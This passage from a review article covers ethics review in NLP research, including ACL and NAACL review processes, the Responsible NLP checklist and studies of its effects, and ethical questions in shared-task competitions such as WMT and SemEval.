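They say less about what happens if management disagrees with the board. "Ideally" the board would have a powerful veto, but they accept that organisations might arrange this differently. If executives can overrule the board, it can only advise them. Because the board keeps a permanent record, executives would still find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them, but an employee who had taken a concern to the board would have to consider the more serious steps on the list.

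The argument about reputation gives executives a reason to listen when a scandal is likely, but not when the people harmed are neither customers nor likely to find out. An outside contractor would be no safer, since a company can hire a more agreeable one the following year.

### Lighter proposals from the two workshops

Schnoebelen wanted designers to consider the goals of everyone a system affects. His main example is a 2016 study in which researchers trained software to recognise criminals by their faces. The designers' goal is safety, but the people the software labels as criminals have goals too. Some will be innocent, and may find it hard to get a job or open a bank account.

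Schnoebelen recommends listing the people a project affects and asking how bad a mistake would be for each group. He also recommends a "premortem", in which a team imagines at the start that the project has ended in disaster and describes how it happened. He thinks managers should have to justify the project, and he rejects both "everyone else is doing it" and "no one else is doing it" as reasons. A review board could use all of these at the planning stage. But Schnoebelen doesn't want to leave ethics to experts, and he asks designers to talk to the communities concerned.

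In *Say the Right Thing Right*, Smiley, Schilder, Plachouras and Leidner (2017) gave a checklist of 12 questions for systems that turn data into text. They wanted companies to keep completed checklists for their review boards. Their own system described economic statistics from the World Bank, which defines North America as Bermuda, Canada and the United States. Sometimes only two of the three have a figure, and a sentence calling one of them the lowest in the region is then true but misleading.

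Smiley and colleagues' sample answers for their own system are more useful on data than on people. They say that data validation catches misleading rankings, missing values and outliers. But they answer the question "How could a user be disadvantaged by the system?" by saying that they anticipate no disadvantages. Elsewhere in the paper they describe several possible ones, such as readers not knowing that a system has tailored a text to them and may have left something out.

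*On the Utility of Lay Summaries and AI Safety Disclosures* (Schmaltz, 2018) proposes that papers about systems for human users include a short lay summary, which explains the work to the public, and a short "AI safety disclosure", which describes how the system might fail. Schmaltz wrote both for an earlier paper on grammar correction, warning in the disclosure that the system might change the gender of pronouns and that learners might copy its mistakes. An institutional review board would not normally see such a paper, because the research involved no human subjects.

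Schmaltz wanted the additions to be voluntary, separate from peer review and tested at a workshop first. He called them a much lighter alternative to Leidner and Plachouras's board and largely independent of it. He also foresaw that authors might copy the same few points from paper to paper until nobody read them. To prevent this, he suggested a growing public collection of inputs that earlier systems had failed on, so that authors would have new results to report.

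### Ethics review at ACL conferences

In March 2020 the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals. Leidner and Plachouras had complained that the 1992 version of this code was voluntary and that breaking it had no consequences. ACL Rolling Review, the shared system that handles submissions for ACL conferences, now reserves the right to reject papers that violate the code.

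In 2021 the conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL) set up an ethics committee of 38 reviewers and two chairs, from 22 countries. Nobody reviewed papers from their own country, in case a decision got them into trouble there. The chairs described the results in NAACL's *Ethics Review Process Report-Back*. The ordinary reviewers flagged 156 of 1,967 submissions (8 percent). The chairs removed flags that seemed mistaken, mostly ones without a written reason, and sent 113 papers to the committee, where each had two reviewers.

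When the chairs made their recommendations, only 30 of these papers still had a good chance of acceptance. The chairs recommended accepting 11 as they were, accepting 15 on conditions and rejecting four on ethical grounds. Other organisers made the final decisions, and the chairs don't know whether any of these papers would have been rejected anyway.

The chairs wanted above all to teach authors and reviewers, and thought that treating the process as a punishment would be counterproductive. They found it useful to discuss revisions with authors whose papers were conditionally accepted, but wished they had started earlier and published their advice sooner. They recommended Larson's paper from the 2017 workshop as an example of good practice in writing about identity.

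Full ethics reviews have become less common since then. According to ACL's *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, about 4 percent of submissions get one, and one reviewer is enough. Most flags still come without a reason. Reviewers must base their objections on the ACL's code, not the laws of their own country. For example, they can't criticise a team for paying less than the British minimum wage, but they can ask whether the pay was a living wage where the annotators live.

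Every author who submits a paper through the system also completes the Responsible NLP checklist, the form that Jinnath and Zhao studied. In the current version, which dates from October 2024 according to ACL Rolling Review, all authors answer questions about limitations and risks. The other questions cover data and software, experiments, human participants and the use of AI assistants. Authors who answer "yes" must say where in the paper the information is, and those who answer "no" can either give a reason or supply the information on the form.

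Answering "no" is not a reason for rejection, but organisers can reject a paper without review if it systematically leaves out these details. They will also reject a paper that has no limitations section, but an ethics section remains optional.

The form draws on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and on two earlier NLP checklists, one for responsible data use and one for reproducibility. None of these comes from the 2017 workshop. The listed sources do not include Mieskes's 2017 checklist, although she contributed to the form as a reproducibility chair of NAACL 2022. Authors should also state whether participants reported their own characteristics ("preferably") or somebody else inferred them. Larson gives similar advice, but the page does not cite him.

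The order of the questions leaves a gap in the review of social media data. The questions on consent and ethics approval come under a heading about annotators and human participants, and Jinnath and Zhao explain that authors who answer "no" to the heading need not justify their answers to the questions below it. A team that collects public posts about mental illness can therefore skip both questions if it does not regard the people who wrote the posts as participants. It must still address de-identification, and under the guidance on licences, researchers should give a legal justification if they use data without consent.

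### Reviewing finished papers and plans

Some problems can't be fixed once a paper is finished. The NAACL chairs point out that if researchers collected data by violating people's privacy, nothing they write in an ethics section can remedy it. The ACL's guidance for ethics reviewers includes an invented review of a system that guesses whether people are gay or transgender. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and can only ask the authors not to release the model, data and code. A board could stop such a project at the planning stage.

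Reviewers at the planning stage have the opposite problem, because they have to predict what a team will do and how its system will behave. A finished paper contains results, but Schmaltz's description of failures would be largely guesswork before the system was built. Conference reviewers, however, see products like the spell checker only if somebody submits a paper about them.

The best evidence on whether late review changes research comes from ICLR, a machine learning conference that publishes rejected submissions and their reviews. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) identified 2,498 ICLR submissions that reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers found later versions of 446 of these, checking each match by hand, and compared the two versions of each paper to see what the authors had done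 about the reviewer's concern.

In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a limitation. Only 76 (17 percent) had changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifiers, seeking ethics approval or adding a safety test.

The 17 percent does not measure the effect of the flags. The researchers did not compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, so some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway. On the other hand, the sample leaves out anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some flags may also have been unjustified. The researchers read the full reviews of 25 papers, chosen to cover different outcomes, and judged that in six cases the authors were already following the practice in question.

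The reviews also suggest why changes are rare. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern. The researchers invited 25 authors to an interview. Three took part, and one of them compared peer review to a "coin flip".

Nishi and colleagues want authors to disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit a paper. ACL Rolling Review already has a broader rule that requires authors to link to the previous submission and respond to every weakness the reviewers raised. It can reject papers whose authors ignore relevant feedback, but authors can avoid the rule by submitting to a conference that doesn't use ACL Rolling Review.

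Evidence on ethics sections and checklists is about what authors write rather than what they do. *Responsible AI Considerations in Text Summarization Research* (2023) reviewed 333 papers from 2020 to 2022 on text summarisation systems. Fewer than 15 percent engaged with responsible AI, although conferences had begun to introduce ethics sections.

Checklists may also reward inaccurate answers. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 submissions that used an earlier ACL reproducibility checklist, in which papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers, but authors who notice the pattern still have a reason to answer "yes". Some authors in the analysis had given the same answer to every question.

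The organisers announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that they would publish the forms of accepted papers, partly in the hope that authors would think harder about answers everyone could see. Jinnath and Zhao still found many poor reasons for "no" in these forms, but some authors may have completed theirs before the announcement, so later conferences will be a fairer test. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum word count, which would get rid of empty answers but could easily lead authors to pad poor ones.

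Another problem is that authors often fill in the checklist at the last moment, according to Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024) in *ACL Ready*. ACL Rolling Review advises authors to read it as early as possible, because they need to arrange things like ethics approval at the start of a project. Galarnyk and colleagues built a language model tool to help, and 92 percent of its 13 test users found it useful and easy to use, but this result doesn't show whether the tool changed anyone's research.

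Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require an ethics submission before the full paper, while authors can still change their data collection and experiments. Their figures can't show whether this would work better, because all the authors they followed received their reviews late.

*ESR* (2021) describes a review of this kind at Stanford University. As part of the process for awarding research grants, a panel from different disciplines discusses the ethical and social effects of AI projects with researchers early on. Like Leidner and Plachouras's board, the panel reviews projects while they can still change, but because its review is tied to research funding, it would not cover a product that a company pays for itself.

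## Rules for competitions between research teams

The organisers of a shared task set rules for many teams at once, whereas ethics reviewers usually look at one project at a time. In 2017 these rules varied widely between tasks. Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks*, wanted a common framework because they thought competition could lead researchers into bad habits.

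### How a shared task runs

Organisers choose a problem, such as translating news from English into Czech, and invite teams to build systems for it. Parra Escartín and colleagues describe four phases. In the training phase, teams receive data for building and adjusting their systems. In the dry run, teams run their systems on a blind test set, whose correct answers they have not seen. In the evaluation phase, the organisers compare the output with a "gold standard" they prepared beforehand, or ask people to judge the output, and then rank the teams. In the adjudication phase, teams can point out problems with the evaluation and check their results.

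Some organisers let teams practise first. At SemEval, an annual series of competitions on meaning in language, one 2026 task on computer-written humour had an eleven-week trial phase before the three-week evaluation period.

In a closed track, teams may train their systems only on the organisers' data. In an open track, teams may also use other data, and the organisers usually accept their descriptions of it without checking. A closed track makes it easier to tell whether the winner had a better method or just more data.

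NLP researchers value shared tasks because results on the same test data are comparable. Researchers who did not take part can later use the data to test their own systems. Some conventions from these competitions, such as the CoNLL file format for analysing sentences, have become standard. The first shared tasks, on speech, date from 1987. In 2020, three major conferences hosted a total of 67.

### Competition as part of the research

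Scientists compete for jobs, grants and space in journals. Unlike most experiments, a shared task also makes competition part of the research, because it ranks the teams. Parra Escartín and colleagues therefore expected shared tasks to have the effects that competition has elsewhere in science. They cite research on genetics, where competition made scientists refuse to share data, and work suggesting that people who distrust their rivals find it easier to excuse their own misconduct. Teams also use good results to impress funders, while poor results can hurt a whole field. In 1966, a critical report on machine translation led to deep cuts in American funding for it.

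Parra Escartín and colleagues argue by analogy. They describe risks but document no misconduct in any shared task, and they even say that trusting teams in open tracks had worked well.

One risk is that teams will be vague in the papers they usually write about their systems after the competition. A team that plans to enter again has a reason to leave out whatever gave it an advantage. Other teams may be vague without meaning to hide anything, because earlier papers were vague and nobody has said what a description should contain.

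Organisers and annotators sometimes enter competitions they work on. They may have seen the test data or had longer to train their system, and an organiser could choose test items that suit it. But some languages have so few specialists that a ban would leave hardly anyone to compete. Parra Escartín and colleagues considered the arguments for and against a ban reasonable, and suggested that organisers announce when they or the annotators are also competing.

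Researchers often don't report failures because they expect journals and conferences to prefer successes, and doctoral students need publications. Several teams may then waste time on the same unsuccessful idea. Some teams may withdraw from a competition if they expect to do badly. A university team might worry about its next grant, and a company about its product's reputation. If the weakest teams leave, an average system can end up at the bottom of the ranking.

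Teams that stay have a reason to aim for a high score rather than a useful system. In machine translation, for example, many researchers tune their systems to BLEU, a metric that measures how much of the wording matches a human translation. A system can score higher without producing translations that readers would prefer.

Replication is difficult when teams do not release their systems, because other researchers have to rebuild them from the descriptions. The dead links Mieskes found were a similar obstacle. Even the original team may find that its best settings no longer work on the next year's data, which makes it hard to say what anyone has learned.

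Some teams have much more computing power than others. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a team that used a terabyte of memory in a 2013 translation task, probably more than any other team had, and raised its BLEU score by about 0.8 percent. Parra Escartín and colleagues suggest that organisers fix the conditions for training and testing in advance.

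### Hiding names and hiding results

Parra Escartín and colleagues planned to survey the field and use the answers to write checklists for organisers, annotators and teams. Their draft had five items:

- whether organisers take part
- whether annotators, or others who saw the data early, take part
- whether the results of the systems will be public, and under what licence
- who contributed to each system, declared when the team submits it
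- whether the lower half of the ranking will be anonymous

The last item was meant for teams afraid of a low rank. But elsewhere in the paper, Parra Escartín and colleagues suggest reporting only the top half of the ranking, which would have quite different results.

Suppose ten teams compete to translate recipes into Welsh. Marta, a doctoral student, comes eighth. She trained her system on extra sentences translated by another program, which made it worse. The team in ninth place did the same thing, and its system also got worse.

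If the organisers anonymise the lower half, the table still has ten rows, but the last five have letters instead of names. Readers can learn from the organisers' summary that the extra sentences failed twice, and a funder can't look up Marta's rank. If the organisers omit the lower half, nobody learns about the failures, and another team may repeat them next year. The team in fifth place, which did better than half the field, also becomes the last in the table, which gives it a new reason to withdraw.

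Anonymity only partly protects Marta. If the organisers have published a list of entrants, anyone can work out that she finished in the lower half. If she writes a paper about her system under her own name, readers can match it to a row in the table. She may have to choose between taking credit for a useful negative result and keeping her rank private.

The organisers of the E2E NLG Challenge, a competition for systems that turn data into text, let teams in the lower half either withdraw their results or make them anonymous. Only the second option keeps the results available to other researchers.

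### Progress before fairness

Nissim and colleagues accepted many of these concerns but thought that advancing the field should come before fair competition. They saw some inequality as unavoidable and believed that making a competition fair might slow research down.

They also thought closed tracks no longer worked. A rule about training data does not cover ready-made components, such as word vectors or part-of-speech taggers, that other people have trained on other text. Banning these would exclude most of the best systems, and requiring everyone to use the same ones would be a burden.

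Their alternative was a "public track", in which teams could use any code, data and models as long as others could obtain them freely afterwards. Teams unable to share could enter a separate "proprietary track". A team with better data would still have an advantage in the first year, but everyone could start from its resources the next year. This would give small laboratories access to the same data and software, but not to hardware such as a terabyte of memory.

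Nissim and colleagues wanted organisers to ask every team what had not worked, perhaps in an online form, and to accept only papers that described their systems clearly and fully. They thought organisers could compete as long as the overview and system papers disclosed it, which past papers had not always done.

The paper reviews about 100 tasks from 2014 to 2016 to find out how often organisers took part. It reports that they did so in 5.8 percent of tasks, but this is probably the percentage of teams, since its table lists 56 organiser teams out of 966. The percentage of tasks must be higher, because 5.8 percent of 100 tasks is about six, and six tasks with a few teams each could not have included 56 organiser teams.

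On a scale from 0 for first place to 1 for last, the organisers' teams averaged 0.08, compared with 0.52 for teams with no company members. Nissim and colleagues suggest that organisers did well because they mostly entered small tasks, with 3.5 teams on average. But the scale takes account of the number of teams, and a team placed at random would average 0.5 in a task of any size. Organisers may do well because they are experts on the problem or because they had the data first, but the figures don't show why.

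### The survey and the final checklist

The promised survey opened on the day of the Valencia workshop and ran until the end of June 2017. It received 175 responses. Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021) analysed 167 of them in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, leaving out eight people who did not know what a shared task was. Of the 167 respondents, 65 had organised a shared task.

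| Opinion or habit | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage | 81% agreed |
| I report positive rather than negative results | 70% tended to |
| I tune my system to the metric rather than to real use | 66% tended to, including 40% who always did |
| Some shared tasks lack replicability | 64% agreed |
| Organisers should publish the data afterwards | 83% strongly agreed |
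| Organisers should state the metrics from the start | 85% strongly agreed |
| Organisers should be allowed to enter their own task | 60% leaned towards yes |
| I am satisfied with how shared tasks are organised | 62% agreed |

The answers on tuning and negative results are the best evidence for the 2017 concerns, because respondents were describing their own behaviour. Some defended tuning to the metric, saying that people enter a competition to win. The concern about withdrawal had less support. Five respondents had considered entering a task and then pulled out. Their reasons included poor documentation, too much work and a system that was not ready. None mentioned fear of a low rank, although five people are too few to settle the matter.

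Respondents disagreed most about whether organisers should compete in their own tasks. Some opponents wanted organisers to provide a baseline score but leave any other systems of their own out of the ranking. Other respondents feared a ban would discourage people from organising tasks. Respondents also disagreed about whether to publish the test data and how much a good result helps with funding. Most liked the idea of a common framework, but some took it to mean a strict set of rules and objected that tasks differ too much.

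Parra Escartín and colleagues advertised the survey on mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. Most questions offered four choices and no "not sure" option, although many comments showed that respondents did not know.

The final checklist has 36 questions under four headings: transparency, reporting and replicability, system ranking, and metrics. Organisers state, for example, whether they, the annotators or the evaluators may compete, whether crowd workers received fair pay, and whether teams must release their code. Parra Escartín and colleagues recommend publishing the answers both when the task opens and in the paper on its results.

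The checklist is deliberately not prescriptive. Organisers could enter their own task, require no code from anyone and still answer every question, though teams would at least know this before entering. The questions on ranking still include both options from 2017, but low-ranked teams can now choose whether to be anonymous. Organisers may also report only the top scores, which would hide Marta's result again.

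### Shared tasks in 2025 and 2026

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs one of the best-known shared tasks, on general translation. WMT (2025) replaced the task's old division by training data with two tracks somewhat like those Nissim and colleagues had proposed. In the constrained track, the final model must have fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the team must release them. The unconstrained track has neither requirement and includes closed models such as GPT. Constrained systems compete only against each other. The size limit helps smaller teams, but other teams may still use larger models during development.

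Both WMT and SemEval want system papers, but only WMT requires them, and in practice the requirement was not strict. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes system papers as optional and lists three entries with neither a paper nor any information about the system. Human judges still evaluated one of these, TranssionTranslate, in four language pairs. For the following year, WMT (2026) announced that it would accept only systems whose teams had filled in a questionnaire about their model.

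SemEval's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that teams need not write a paper, but that even a low-scoring system may offer useful insights. POLAR Shared Task's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), for a task on polarisation, strongly encourages teams that did badly to publish. Participants also review each other's papers, according to SemEval's *First Call for Task Proposals*. Rivals should be good at noticing a missing detail, though they may also want that detail for their own systems.

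The 2025 translation task also showed what can happen when teams tune to a metric. In August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published an automatic ranking in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* and warned that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics behind it. Shy-hunyuan-MT, whose developers had used two similar metrics as a training signal, came first in all but one of the language pairs.

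Human judges later preferred Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs. The automatic and human rankings differed most for Egyptian Arabic, where Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking but human judges scored it 3.2 out of 100, against 77 for GPT-4.1. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems often wrote standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mistake that some metrics are likely to miss. Still, Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best constrained system in ten language pairs, so tuning to a metric does not necessarily produce a bad system.

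The automatic ranking also helped decide which systems human judges evaluated, because the organisers could not afford to evaluate them all, so a team could gain a place by tuning to the metrics. For 2026, WMT planned to publish no preliminary automatic ranking and to have people evaluate nearly every system. It would exclude only obviously broken systems and, if there were too many, some of the weakest unconstrained ones.

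Neither WMT's rules for these two years nor SemEval's general guidance covers organisers who enter their own task. The question is more complicated than it was in 2017, because the WMT organisers now add commercial models to the ranking for comparison, and some organisers work for the companies that make these models. One such company is Cohere, whose model Command A was in the 2025 ranking and was also one of two language models that scored translations for the automatic ranking. Cohere employees were the human judges for translation from English to Italian, and they did not obviously favour their company's model, which ranked between fifth and tenth. Kocmi and colleagues disclose these roles, so readers can take them into account, much as Nissim and colleagues had recommended.

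Test data may already be in a model's training data, a newer problem that the 2021 checklist does not mention. Organisers can't check this for closed models, so Kocmi and colleagues looked for recent texts, including news from February 2025 and an amateur story published online that April, and ordered new translations of them. The two Japanese stories were recent additions to a digital archive, but their author wrote them in 1938 and 1942. A model might have been trained on copies from elsewhere, though not on the new translations.
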